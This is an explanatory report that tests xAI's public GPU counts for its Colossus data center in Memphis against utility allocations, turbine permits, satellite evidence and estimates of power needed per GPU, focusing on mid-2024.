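# xAI's Colossus GPU Counts Checked Against Power, Permit and Turbine Evidence

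## What xAI claimed about its Memphis site

Colossus is a data center in southwest Memphis, Tennessee, that the artificial-intelligence company xAI built in 2024 to train its chatbot, Grok. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026. The building, on Paul R. Lowry Road, was an Electrolux appliance factory before xAI filled it with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train large AI models. The site has been called Colossus 1 since xAI began a second Memphis data center in 2025. The AI developer Anthropic signed for all of Colossus 1's capacity in May 2026, according to *Colossus 1* (2026), a profile of the site by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing.

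Musk and xAI put the number of GPUs at 100,000 in the summer of 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 230,000 in July 2025. Outsiders had no way to count the chips, but they could check whether the site had enough electricity to run that many at once. A cluster of this size needs a new substation or a row of gas turbines, and both leave public records.

### Who held the evidence

Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city utility, knew the most about the site's supply. In a fact sheet, MLGW (2024) described itself as the only provider of electricity and natural gas in Shelby County, which makes it the source of the site's grid power and of piped gas for any generators there. The fact sheet also declined to speak for xAI. MLGW's figures are good evidence of how many megawatts it could deliver, but they are no evidence of how many chips were in the building. MLGW also did not consider it its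 job to judge the project. Its general counsel, Sink (2024), wrote that the utility's role was to determine whether it could provide service safely and reliably.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, sells MLGW its electricity. TVA's board must approve any industrial customer that wants more than 100 megawatts (MW), according to Industrial News' *TVA approves Elon Musk’s controversial data centre plan for more power*. The board approved xAI's request in November 2024, but its vote did not verify xAI's chip count. "We have an obligation to serve, so our answer will always be yes," said TVA's chief executive, Jeff Lyash, who added that TVA could set conditions (LPM, 2024). One condition was a demand response program, under which xAI uses less power when regional demand peaks.

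The Shelby County Health Department issues air permits for the site, including permits for gas turbines, so its files are evidence of how many turbines xAI could run and how large they were. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) opposed those permits and commissioned aerial and thermal images of the turbines. Its campaign began before the turbines became the main dispute. The Memphis coalition's *Memphis community opposition to TVA and MLGW request* (2024), a July letter that MLGW attributed to SELC, set out four local groups' objections to a 150 MW supply. The groups feared for the grid's reliability and argued that the project lacked local approvals. SELC had a motive to find many turbines, but anyone can check its count against the images.

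The Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, supported the project. The trade outlet Data Center Dynamics quoted the Chamber's president, Ted Townsend, welcoming the data center as the "largest multi-billion dollar investment in the city of Memphis's history". The Chamber also relayed updates on the site's progress. Its figures for grid power can be checked against MLGW's own documents, but no comparable documents support its GPU counts.

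### The claims in their own words

Musk made most of the claims himself on X. Tom's Hardware (2024) reproduced his post of 22 July 2024, and Fortune (2024) reproduced the one of 2 September. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk is doubling the world's largest AI GPU cluster* includes another from late October, and LatestLY carried the July 2025 breakdown. The figure of 200,000 GPUs came with the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025 and also appears on xAI's page about the site, *Our gigafactory of compute*. Musk repeated it on CNBC that May, and Musk Wiki's *CNBC / David Faber (2025, secondary)* copied his sentence from the network's transcript.

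| Date | Exact wording | Carried by |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2024 | "training started at ~4:20am local time"; "100k liquid-cooled H100s on a single RDMA fabric" | Tom's Hardware |
| 2 September 2024 | "brought our Colossus 100k H100 training cluster online"; "will double in size to 200k (50k H200s) in a few months" | Fortune |
| 28 October 2024 | "Soon to become a 200k H100/H200 training cluster in a single building" | Tom's Hardware |
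| 17 February 2025 | "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs" | Epoch AI |
| February 2025 | "Doubled to 200K GPUs" | xAI |
| 20 May 2025 | "over 200,000 GPUs, training coherently" | Musk Wiki |
| 22 July 2025 | "230k GPUs, including 30k GB200s, are operational for training Grok" | LatestLY |

Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips belong to its Hopper generation, and the GB200 belongs to the next, Blackwell. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) is a networking method that lets one machine read another's memory without involving the second machine's processor. A "single RDMA fabric" is therefore one such network connecting all the chips, whether or not they are all in use.

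Musk's July 2024 post did not clearly state how many GPUs were training. He thanked the teams for starting training in one sentence and gave the size of the cluster in the next. Tom's Hardware combined the two and reported that the cluster "began AI training using 100,000" GPUs. The Stack's *Has Elon Musk's xAI broken a supercomputer deployment record?* reports Musk's boast that it took only nineteen days to go "from getting hardware to beginning training". Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on the cluster, traces that figure to Nvidia, which counted from the arrival of the first rack. A company can start training on its first few racks, before the rest are installed. In September, six weeks after the July post, Musk announced that the team had just brought the 100,000-GPU cluster online, 122 days "from start to finish". If every chip had been training since July, there would have been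 little left to bring online. Within days of the July post, Data Center Dynamics wrote that it was "not clear how much of the cluster is online" and that training was unlikely to have begun at all, since debugging takes time.

"Online", the September word, fits several situations. It could mean that the network was up, that every hall had at least some working servers, or that all 100,000 chips were computing. Journalists chose different meanings. Fortune reported that the data center "houses" 100,000 H100s, which is a statement about installation. Tom's Hardware's *xAI Colossus supercomputer with 100K H100 GPUs comes online* had it using "as many as 100,000" for training. By late October Tom's Hardware was dating the start of training on the 100,000 to about two weeks earlier, nearly three months after the same outlet had first reported it. (Anonymous sources, meanwhile, disputed that all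 the chips ran.)

xAI's figures for the doubling are also inconsistent. Its page gives two totals, 200,000 and 180,000, and describes each as H100s in "a single interconnected cluster". Epoch AI lists 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s for the same month. That mix agrees with Musk's September forecast. It also agrees with the press release in which Nvidia gave the target as 200,000 "Hopper GPUs", a term that covers both chips, as quoted in Wccftech's *xAI Is Now In The Process Of Doubling The Size Of Its*. The mix matters little for power, since both chips have a maximum rating of 700 watts for the module alone.

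xAI's claims imply two different dates for reaching 200,000 GPUs. The company says that it built the first half in 122 days and doubled it in 92. Counting 92 days from the start of September 2024 gives early December. But xAI's timeline puts the full 200,000 in February 2025, 276 days after groundbreaking, which is 62 days longer than the two build periods combined. Either the 92 days began about two months after the first half was finished, or the two figures measure different things. Anyone checking the claim against the power supply has to check December and February separately.

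Buntz (2025), in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’*, wrote that xAI trained Grok 3 on a supercomputer that, by the company's account, includes 200,000 H100s. But according to Teslarati's summary of the launch, Grok 3 finished pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, in early January. If the doubling was complete only in February, pre-training cannot have used all 200,000, so a cluster's size when a model is announced is a poor guide to how many chips trained it.

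By May 2025 the press was claiming more than that the GPUs were "online". BigDATAwire's *Colossus AI Hits 200,000 GPUs as Musk Ramps Up AI Ambitions* (2025) announced "full operational capacity", with 200,000 GPUs "all running on Tesla Megapack batteries". Megapacks store electricity but don't generate it, so a cluster can't run on them for long. Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* described the same batteries as backup for outages and peak hours. In this case, Musk soon claimed as much as the press had. He told CNBC that over 200,000 GPUs were "training coherently", a phrase that Li (2025) also reported in *Musk Sees xAI Continues Spending Spree for AI Chips*. A natural reading is that all the GPUs worked together, which is the strongest claim in the table.

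Two months later he made the weaker claim that the chips were "operational for training", which can be true of idle chips. Tom's Hardware broke the 230,000 down into 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s. Epoch AI's figure of 276,000 for the same hardware is consistent with that count because it is in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing performance in which each GB200 counts as about two and a half H100s. In 2026, Anthropic gave a slightly lower chip count of more than 220,000.

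### Five states of a GPU

A GPU that xAI has claimed for Colossus can be in any of five conditions. Knowing which condition each claim refers to clears up much of this confusion.

| State | What has to be true | Can power evidence test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | xAI has agreed to buy the chip, which may still be at a factory | No |
| Installed | The chip is in a rack in Memphis, with cables and cooling | No |
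| Supplied with power | The site has enough electricity for this chip and all the others at the same moment | Yes |
| Running at the same time as all the others | Every claimed chip is computing at once | It can rule this out, but cannot establish it |
| Working on one training job | All the chips share the computation for a single model | It can rule this out, but cannot establish it |

Some of xAI's numbers include GPUs it had not even ordered. In December 2024, an xAI executive told city leaders about an expansion to 1 million GPUs, while MLGW was still working to meet the company's initial power requests (Fortune, 2025). SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, later wrote that Nvidia had set GPUs aside for Colossus 2 but that xAI still had to raise the money for them.

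Kennedy (2024), in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, toured the building and reported four data halls of 25,000 GPUs each, already "up and running". Supermicro, which supplied about half of the racks, sponsored the tour, and Musk and his team approved it, so the account comes from a friendly source. It is still good evidence that the racks were installed, but weaker evidence that all of them were computing at once, because a visitor cannot see the load on 100,000 chips. Kennedy could not open one of the servers because they were busy with training jobs, and the plural "jobs" leaves open whether any single job spanned the four halls. Lockwood repeats a rumor that xAI had not designed the halls to run as one system, but a power bill cannot confirm or refute this because it does not show how the network is set up.

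Electricity supply limits how many installed chips can run at the same time. If a site had 200,000 chips and power for 120,000, its owner could run the halls in rotation so that every chip did some work over a week. The owner could then truthfully call all 200,000 operational, although they would never all be running at once.

### Why a shortfall counts for more than a surplus

The test is a single inequality. Let *N* be the number of GPUs in the claim, *w* the least power the site needs for each running GPU, with its share of the server and the cooling, and *P* the most power the site could draw on the date of the claim. All the chips can run at once only if

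*P* ≥ *N* × *w*.

A site's power supply can disprove a claim about how many chips were running, but it can't confirm one. To use round numbers, 100,000 chips that each need at least 1 kilowatt would need at least 100 MW together. If the site could draw only 60 MW, at most 60,000 were running, and a claim of 100,000 would be false. If it could draw 160 MW, it had enough power for all 100,000, but some or all of them might still have been in crates, waiting for network cables, or idle between jobs.

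The refutation applies only to the claim that all the chips ran at once, not to the claim that they were "installed" or to weaker senses of "online". It also depends on a full count of the power supply and a low enough value for *w*. Kennedy noted that AI servers do not draw their full rated power around the clock, and an operator short of electricity can run its chips below maximum power. Batteries can cover a brief gap, but they have to recharge from the same supply.

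Estimating *P* takes most of the work. It has two parts, one of which is the grid allocation, the most power the utility has agreed to deliver. According to MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), the site had 8 MW of immediate capacity, with 50 MW due by 1 August 2024 and a 150 MW substation to follow in 2025. MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, told the city council that xAI could use 150 MW at peak times, the television station WREG reported. In a 2025 update, MLGW listed 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one, for a total of 150 MW. The site may draw less than its allocation, and demand response sometimes requires it to.

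Behind-the-meter generation is electricity that a customer makes on or near its own site and uses there, so it never passes through the utility's meter. At Colossus, it came from gas turbines. Anyone who looked only at MLGW's figures would miss this electricity and could wrongly conclude that the site was short of power.

Permits and photographs of the turbines give evidence of their nameplate capacity, the maximum output as rated by the manufacturer. Lockwood records at least one 16 MW unit at the site. Such a turbine produces less in hot weather and nothing during maintenance, and an operator may keep some machines as spares, so adding up nameplate ratings overstates the available power in xAI's favor. A total below what the chips need would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, while a total only slightly above it might be too low after subtracting spares and hot-weather losses.

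Epoch AI lists 139 MW of IT power (the electricity for computing equipment alone) for 100,000 GPUs in September 2024, and 278 MW for 200,000 in February 2025. The power doubles exactly with the chips, which suggests that Epoch AI multiplied the claimed count by a fixed amount per GPU. Its listed sources include Musk's breakdown of the chips. If so, the estimates show how much power the claimed count implies, but they aren't evidence that the site had that power.

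## How much power a given number of GPUs needs

Converting a power supply into a number of GPUs requires a value for *w*, the power needed per running GPU. It is the product of two numbers: IT power per GPU and power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the power entering the whole facility divided by the power reaching the computers. A PUE of 1.25 means that cooling, pumps, lighting and electrical losses add a quarter to what the computers use. The formula is then:

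most GPUs that can run at once = firm facility power ÷ (IT power per GPU × PUE)

Firm power is what the site can count on continuously.

### From the chip to the whole site

H100s usually come eight to a server. Nvidia rates its own eight-GPU model, the DGX H100, at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1,275 watts per GPU. Each GPU itself accounts for 700 of those watts, and the other 575 go to CPUs, memory, network cards, fans and losses in the power supplies. Colossus uses servers from Supermicro and other makers, but Nvidia's rating is a close approximation for them because the GPUs are the same.

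A cluster also needs storage, management servers and network switches. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) added their power use, based on Nvidia's reference design, and arrived at 11,112 watts per server, or 1,389 watts per GPU. It noted that the reference design has somewhat more storage than the servers other manufacturers build around the same chips.

Cooling and losses are harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Epoch AI got 1.4 by averaging two published values, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute for data centers above 30 megawatts (MW) and 1.35 from SemiAnalysis for sites with Nvidia's AI chips. But Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents an older dataset, cites a federal report that gave an average of 1.14 for specialized AI facilities in 2023. Part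 of the gap arises because 1.14 is a yearly average, while *Methodology*'s figures are for peak load, and cooling uses the most power on hot days.

Colossus could plausibly be at either end of the range. Its servers are liquid-cooled, and Patel and colleagues estimated that piping liquid directly to the chips could take 0.2 to 0.3 off a site's PUE and about 10% off each rack's power by removing fans. But xAI was converting an old factory in a hurry, and the liquid itself still has to be cooled.

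| What is included | Watts per GPU | Total for 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chip module only | 700 | 70 MW |
| Whole server at its maximum rating | 1,275 | 128 MW |
| Server, storage and network (IT power) | 1,389 | 139 MW |
| The same, with a PUE of 1.14 | 1,583 | 158 MW |
| The same, with a PUE of 1.4 | 1,945 | 194 MW |

### Why the published figures differ

Three widely circulated estimates of the power needed for 100,000 H100s range from 70 to 155 MW. The lowest is from Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'*, which multiplied 100,000 by 700 watts and warned that servers, networking and cooling would need additional power. Because this estimate is the GPU count multiplied by a fixed wattage, it provides no independent evidence of how many GPUs there are.

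Epoch AI's 139 MW of IT power comes to 1.39 kW per GPU, almost exactly the SemiAnalysis figure of 1,389 watts. Epoch AI's general rule is to multiply server power by 1.14 to cover the rest of the cluster, which would give 145 MW using Nvidia's 10.2 kW server rating. Epoch AI therefore either assumed a server power of slightly under 10 kW or used the 1,389 watts directly.

The highest figure, 155 MW or 1.55 kW per GPU, is from Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis. The extra 16 MW over Epoch AI's figure is probably not for cooling, although Tom's Hardware reported the 155 MW as the power needed "to run 100,000 GPUs", which sounds like a total for the whole site. A month earlier, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) had described 155 MW as capacity for "AI servers and networking" and put the critical IT power of such a cluster at about 150 MW. The components it lists, 700 watts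 for the chip, 575 for the rest of the server and about 10% for everything else, add up to roughly 140 MW. The remaining 10 to 15 MW looks like rounding or a planning margin. The same article estimated that the cluster would use 1.59 terawatt-hours in a year, an average of about 182 MW, so cooling must come on top of the 150 MW.

Patel made two other estimates in July 2024 that started from the site's power supply. He thought 7 MW would run about 4,000 GPUs, or 1.75 kW each, and 43 MW would run about 32,000 "if you're limiting power some", or 1.34 kW each. These estimates are a better guide to how much power he thought each GPU needed with everything included.

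Epoch AI lists 278 MW for the 200,000-GPU cluster in one place and 280 MW in an older dataset. The 278 MW is IT power alone, but the 280 MW appears to be facility power, because the formula for the older dataset includes PUE.

### What the servers draw in practice

All of these figures start from the manufacturer's maximum, but real servers draw less. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) metered one eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory while it trained a 13-billion-parameter language model. The server drew a median of 7.9 kW and a maximum of 8.4 kW. In a stress test that loaded the GPUs, processors and memory together, it peaked at 8.48 kW, still well below the rated 10.2 kW. The researchers concluded that racks built for five such servers at the rated maximum could safely take a sixth.

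Servers that work together spend some of their time waiting for each other, so *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines the single-server Brookhaven readings with published benchmark runs on up to 64 servers. Even in the most demanding runs, average draw was no more than 76% of the rating. In the run closest to xAI's kind of work, 64 servers training a model the size of GPT-3 averaged 7.67 kW each, with a peak of 8.45 kW. That run used only 512 GPUs, and nobody has published such readings for 100,000.

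SemiAnalysis's estimate was about right. It described 10.2 kW as a server's expected average power, whereas Nvidia's documents give that figure as the maximum, but it then assumed that equipment would use 80% of its design power over time. That 80% and the PUE of 1.25 cancel out, so the average draw of the whole site comes back to 1.39 kW per GPU.

Servers draw much less power under lighter loads. When the Brookhaven server trained an image classifier in small batches, its GPUs were busy only 36% of the time and it drew 4.7 kW. It drew 1.86 kW when idle. At that rate, 100,000 idle H100s would need about 23 MW for their servers alone.

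### The results

The low value is 1.2 kW per GPU. It takes the 7.7 kW average from the 64-server run, adds 9% for storage and the rest of the network, and applies the PUE of 1.14. This describes an efficient site with batteries or another way to absorb short peaks. The high value is 2.0 kW per GPU, based on Nvidia's 10.2 kW rating, Epoch AI's factor of 1.14 for the rest of the cluster and a PUE of 1.4. An engineer would plan for about that much if every server had to be able to run at full power on the hottest day.

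The 230,000 GPUs that Musk claimed in July 2025 need a separate calculation because 30,000 of them were GB200s. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) lists that chip at 1,200 watts, against 700 for an H100. According to SemiAnalysis, a rack of 72 draws 123.6 kW, or about 1.7 kW per GPU, excluding the rest of the cluster and the cooling. Epoch AI's total for the site rises by 62 MW when the 30,000 GB200s are added, or 2.1 kW of IT power each. The table uses a low value of 1.6 kW per GPU, which assumes that these racks also average 76% of their rating, and a high value of 2.9 kW.

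| Starting point | At the low value (1.2 kW per H100) | At the high value (2.0 kW per H100) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 MW of firm power | 6,700 GPUs | 4,000 GPUs |
| 50 MW of firm power | 42,000 GPUs | 25,000 GPUs |
| 150 MW of firm power | 125,000 GPUs | 75,000 GPUs |
| 300 MW of firm power | 250,000 GPUs | 150,000 GPUs |
| 100,000 H100s | 120 MW | 200 MW |
| 200,000 H100s and H200s | 240 MW | 400 MW |
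| 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 GB200s | 290 MW | 490 MW |

The last row is more uncertain because Musk's GB200 figure could refer to modules or single GPUs. Strictly, a GB200 is a module with two GPUs, but people in the industry usually count single GPUs, and Epoch AI reads Musk's figure that way. If he meant modules, the site would need roughly another 50 to 90 MW.

### Power caps and load swings

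If xAI had capped its H100s at 500 watts each, it would have saved up to 200 watts per chip plus the power for cooling, and the low value would fall from 1.2 kW to about 1.0 kW. All the chips would still be running, but more slowly. A claimed GPU count could therefore be true even if the cluster did less work than the same number of uncapped GPUs would.

A power cap slows some jobs more than others. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from cloud data centers in which power draw stayed only about 3% below the rated maximum during training, but about 21% below it during inference, the work of answering users' queries. This seems to conflict with the Brookhaven result, where a server in full training stayed 18% below its rating. The GPUs probably come close to their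 own limit during training, and the unused capacity is in the rest of the server. If so, even a cap slightly below the GPUs' rated maximum would limit them during training, which is what xAI says it built Colossus for.

Training also makes the load fluctuate. Thousands of GPUs compute at the same time, then pause together to exchange results or save their progress. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) lists pauses that last from milliseconds to a few seconds, and quotes Meta's engineers on swings of tens of megawatts in a cluster of 24,000 H100s with 30 MW of IT capacity. Fossil-fuel power stations can change their output by only 5 to 50 MW per minute, which is far too slow to follow these swings.

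A site without batteries needs enough power to supply the peaks. In the 64-server run, the peak was 10% above the average, which would raise the low value to about 1.3 kW. Some operators have instead run dummy calculations on the GPUs during the pauses, which keeps the load steady but always close to its peak.

### Spare generators and summer heat

Power caps and load swings change the formula's denominator. The numerator, firm power, depends on how the site generates its electricity.

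Engineers call the practice of keeping one generator in reserve N+1. Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications* require the same principle for the circuits that feed the racks, because if one server loses power, a training job stops on every server it is using. An operator in a hurry might still run every generator at once and accept the interruptions, since large clusters often fail for other reasons and already need a quick way to recover. Patel and Nishball calculated that a network link in a new 100,000-GPU cluster would fail within about 26 minutes of the cluster starting.

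Hot weather also reduces the power available. A gas turbine draws in a roughly fixed volume of air, and hot air is thinner, so the turbine burns less fuel. Take a hypothetical plant of ten 16 MW turbines, with a nameplate capacity of 160 MW. Keeping one turbine in reserve leaves 144 MW, and if a hot afternoon cut the output of the other nine by 10%, about 130 MW would remain. At the low value for power per GPU, the plant would run 108,000 GPUs instead of the 133,000 that its nameplate capacity implies. At the high value, it would run 65,000 instead of 80,000.

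Cooling also needs the most power on hot afternoons, when xAI is most likely to have to cut its grid use under its demand response program. A cluster that can run all its GPUs in January may therefore be unable to do so in August with the same equipment.

### What batteries can and cannot supply

A battery's rating in megawatts is the maximum rate at which it can release electricity, and the energy it stores determines how long it can sustain that rate. The systems that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe can run at full output for two to four hours, so a 150 MW battery bank of this kind stores 300 to 600 megawatt-hours.

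Suppose a site has 150 MW of firm power and 200,000 GPUs that need 240 MW, the low value in the table. Batteries that store 300 MWh (two hours at 150 MW) can cover the missing 90 MW for three hours and twenty minutes before they are empty, and batteries that store twice as much can cover it for six hours and forty minutes. Recharging them at the same rate takes 90 MW of the site's supply and leaves 60 MW, enough for about 50,000 GPUs. Over the whole cycle, the GPUs average slightly less than 150 MW because charging and discharging lose some energy. Adding more batteries lengthens the cycle but doesn't raise the average.

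Batteries are good at absorbing swings in load. They respond within milliseconds, so a site that has them can size its supply for the average load instead of the peak. With peaks 10% above the average, as in the 64-server run, the same supply can then power about 10% more GPUs. Batteries can also carry the load while a spare generator starts. If the operator has charged them beforehand, they can replace some of the grid power during a demand response event, but utilities expect these events to last three to six hours, longer than a two-hour battery can run at full output.

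### How wide the error band is

The range from 1.2 to 2.0 kW amounts to 1.55 kW per GPU, with an error of about 30% either way. That middle value matches Patel's figure, although his most likely leaves out cooling. The range reflects reasonable assumptions and has no statistical confidence level. Estimates from cooling equipment, the other common method, are no more precise. Epoch AI expects its own to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power 80% of the time.

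The range is too wide to settle some of the most interesting cases. With 150 MW of firm power, a site could run 100,000 H100s at the low value but only 75,000 at the high one. With 300 MW, it could run 200,000 at the low value and 150,000 at the high one, and 230,000 would fit only if nearly every assumption favored xAI. Whether the power is enough in such cases depends on details like the season, the number of spare turbines and whether the chips' power was capped.

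For other combinations, the conclusion is the same whichever value is used. The old substation had 8 MW available, but 100,000 working H100s need 15 to 25 times that, and their servers would need more than 8 MW even when idle. A 50 MW supply is also too small, since they need at least 2.4 times as much. And 200,000 GPUs could not all have trained at once on 150 MW, because they need 240 MW at the low value and would still need about 200 MW with a 500-watt cap. Turbines could have made up any of these shortfalls. A firm supply of 300 MW is ample for 100,000 H100s on every assumption used here.

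## July and August 2024: the first power checks

On 22 July 2024, when Musk announced that training had started in Memphis, the grid could supply the site with about 8 MW through the substation next door, which had served the Electrolux factory. The utility, MLGW, described this arrangement in *xAi Project Quick Facts*, a fact sheet dated the next day. MLGW planned to raise the substation's capacity to 50 MW by adding several circuit breakers at xAI's expense. WREG reported that MLGW's chief executive had already told the city council the upgrade would cost $760,000 and be ready by 1 August.

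The 50 MW was a new total that included the existing 8 MW. Data Center Dynamics treated it as an addition, and both it and Tom's Hardware thought the power depended on a TVA agreement xAI had yet to sign. But according to the fact sheet, xAI needed the TVA board's approval only for the full 150 MW it wanted, and MLGW and xAI had already signed four electric service agreements. The upgrade came roughly on time. CNBC's *Elon Musk's xAI accused of worsening Memphis smog with unauthorized gas turbines* (2024) reports that MLGW said it started providing 50 MW at the beginning of August. The utility's 2025 figure of 8 MW for the same substation is consistent with this, because by then a new substation was carrying the rest of xAI's allocation.

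xAI could not get the remaining 100 MW that summer. MLGW's conditions were the board's approval, enrollment in a demand response program, $1.7 million of work on a 161-kilovolt transmission line and a new substation. On 1 August, Sink confirmed that MLGW would not serve the 150 MW load until the upgrades were finished. She said federal law kept the engineering studies confidential, so outsiders could not check them. The board had not yet voted on 29 July, the date of the Southern Environmental Law Center's letter. *Memphis community opposition to TVA and MLGW request to provide 150 MW* (2024) quoted a 2023 notice in which TVA said that western Tennessee needed more resources to keep transmission voltages within limits.

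Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected the new substation to be ready in the fourth quarter of 2024, and xAI wanted the full 150 MW by the end of that year. MLGW told a public meeting on 10 August that the substation would be ready in 2025, which proved correct.

xAI had apparently received all 100,000 H100s. A week before Musk's post, Surrett and Hardiman's *XAI supercomputer to turn on mid-August* quoted a source close to the company who said so. Workers still had to install the chips in racks and place the racks in the four data halls, and xAI planned to start the supercomputer on 15 August.

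### Patel's estimate and its correction

Patel checked Musk's claim against the power supply within about a day and posted his reasoning on X. He first looked at grid power. He said the site was drawing 7 MW, enough to run about 4,000 GPUs, so he thought xAI could not possibly be running the cluster.

He then examined satellite images and saw 14 mobile generators, each the size of a semi-trailer, connected to what looked like four mobile substations. He thought the generators were 2.5 MW gas units from VoltaGrid, a supplier of portable power. Together they would produce 35 MW, and 8 MW from the grid would bring the total to 43 MW. On 23 July he posted that this was "basically enough for 1 32k island" with some power limits. An island is a block of GPUs that share one fast network. He wrote that there should be enough power for two islands, or about 64,000 GPUs, once the grid supplied 50 MW.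 He estimated that all 100,000 GPUs would need 155 MW, which would require finishing the new substation early or adding more generators.

The table compares his results with the range of 1.2 to 2.0 kW per GPU for the whole site.

| Supply | Patel's estimate | GPUs at 1.2 kW each | GPUs at 2.0 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 MW (grid only) | about 4,000 | 5,800 | 3,500 |
| 43 MW (8 MW grid, 35 MW generators) | about 32,000, with power limits | 36,000 | 21,500 |
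| 85 MW (50 MW grid, 35 MW generators) | about 64,000 | 71,000 | 42,500 |
| 155 MW | 100,000 | 129,000 | 77,500 |

All four of his estimates fall inside the range, but the middle two are near the top and need favorable assumptions. At the 1.55 kW per GPU he used for the full cluster, a 43 MW supply would run about 28,000 GPUs. Running 32,000 would require cutting the power per GPU by about 13%, which is presumably what he meant by limiting power. An island is also 32,000 GPUs, so he was judging whether one island would roughly fit rather than calculating an exact number.

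His figure for August works only if the generators stayed on after the grid upgrade. With 50 MW alone, 64,000 GPUs would have 780 watts each, hardly more than the chip module's 700-watt rating. Both his July and August figures also depend on every generator running at its full rating with none in reserve, but losing one of the 14 would reduce the 43 MW by only 6%.

The first estimate was wrong because Patel treated the grid connection as the site's whole power supply. He correctly calculated that 7 MW would run only about 4,000 GPUs, but the site had roughly six times that much power, most of it from generators that the utility's electricity figures did not include.

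MLGW's fact sheet suggested a source for the missing power. It listed a 16-inch gas main serving the site and an agreement for xAI to move gas through the utility's pipeline. *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (Hardiman, 2024) reported that xAI had built its own gas main to feed the turbines. Piped gas also answers an objection about fuel. In a post that Tom's Hardware reproduced, an X user calculated that generators for the full cluster would burn 124,000 gallons of gasoline a day, which seemed impossible without special infrastructure.

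Data Center Dynamics soon misreported Patel's corrected figure. He had calculated how many GPUs the power supply could run, but the outlet wrote that, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, xAI "has around 32,000 GPUs currently". If the Daily Memphian's source was right, xAI already had three times that many in Memphis.

### The turbines in SELC's August letter

A month later, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) found much more generating capacity. On 26 August it wrote to the Shelby County Health Department on behalf of local environmental groups, copying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The letter, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), lists at least 18 gas turbines with a combined capacity of about 100 MW. Four were 16 MW machines made by Solar Turbines, totaling 64 MW, and the other 14 were smaller units of a reported 2.5 MW each, totaling 35 MW. Three more turbines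 appeared to be on site but not yet operating.

The turbine count came from satellite images that SELC got through a subscription to Planet, and anyone with access to the same images could repeat it. The model of the four large turbines was visible from the edge of xAI's property and in a Daily Memphian photograph published on 10 August. SELC could then take each turbine's 16 MW rating from the manufacturer's data sheet, which makes the 64 MW total solid evidence of nameplate capacity.

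The 35 MW figure has weaker support, and it does not independently confirm Patel's estimate. SELC said in a footnote that the make and model of the small units were unclear. It cited Yahoo's republication of the Tom's Hardware article about Patel's posts for the 2.5 MW rating. Both calculations therefore depend on one reading of satellite images by someone outside xAI. Data Center Dynamics had linked a different company, Quantum Fuel Systems, to the generators. If each small unit produced only 1 MW, the total would be 78 MW instead of 99 MW.

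Patel's July count did not include the four large turbines. Either xAI brought them in after the satellite passed over, or he overlooked them. He needed to account for 155 MW for 100,000 GPUs and could account for 85 MW in August. The large turbines added 64 MW, nearly all of the missing 70 MW.

SELC wanted the health department to find out whether the turbines were running without permits and, if so, to shut them down. On 1 August a county attorney replied to SELC's records request, relaying that the department had no construction or operating applications for the address and no notes of any meeting about xAI. Permit files later became some of the best evidence about the site, but an estimate based on them that August would have put its turbine capacity at zero.

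xAI's reported position was that it did not need permits. A source close to the company had told the Daily Memphian that the site could operate the turbines "by right for 364 days", apparently a reference to an exemption for temporary engines. According to E&E News' *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines*, xAI argued that the machines were both temporary and too small to need permits. SELC replied that federal standards cover any turbine that burns more than 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, even a portable one, and that each 16 MW machine burns about 155 million.

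*Musk's xAI accused of using unauthorized gas turbines at data center* (Davidson, 2024) reports that the health department said the EPA had jurisdiction over the matter. Neither the EPA's regional office nor xAI responded to CNBC. The argument was about the law, and the health department's reported answer did not include a different number of turbines or a different capacity.

### Epoch AI's figure for 11 August

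Epoch AI later estimated that Colossus had 25,000 H100-equivalents and 35 MW of IT power on 11 August 2024. Multiplying 25,000 GPUs by Epoch AI's usual 1.39 kW per GPU gives about 35 MW, so the match with the combined rating of the 14 small generators is almost certainly a coincidence. One data hall holds 25,000 GPUs, so Epoch AI may have assumed that one of the four halls was working. Its entry for that date has no note on the evidence.

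With cooling and losses, 35 MW of IT power becomes 40 to 49 MW for the whole site. By then the grid and the small generators could supply 85 MW, and the large turbines, if they were already running, would have raised the total to 149 MW. If Epoch AI is right, a power shortage was no longer keeping the other 75,000 GPUs from running on 11 August. More likely, they were still being installed and connected, which would fit with a planned start on 15 August.

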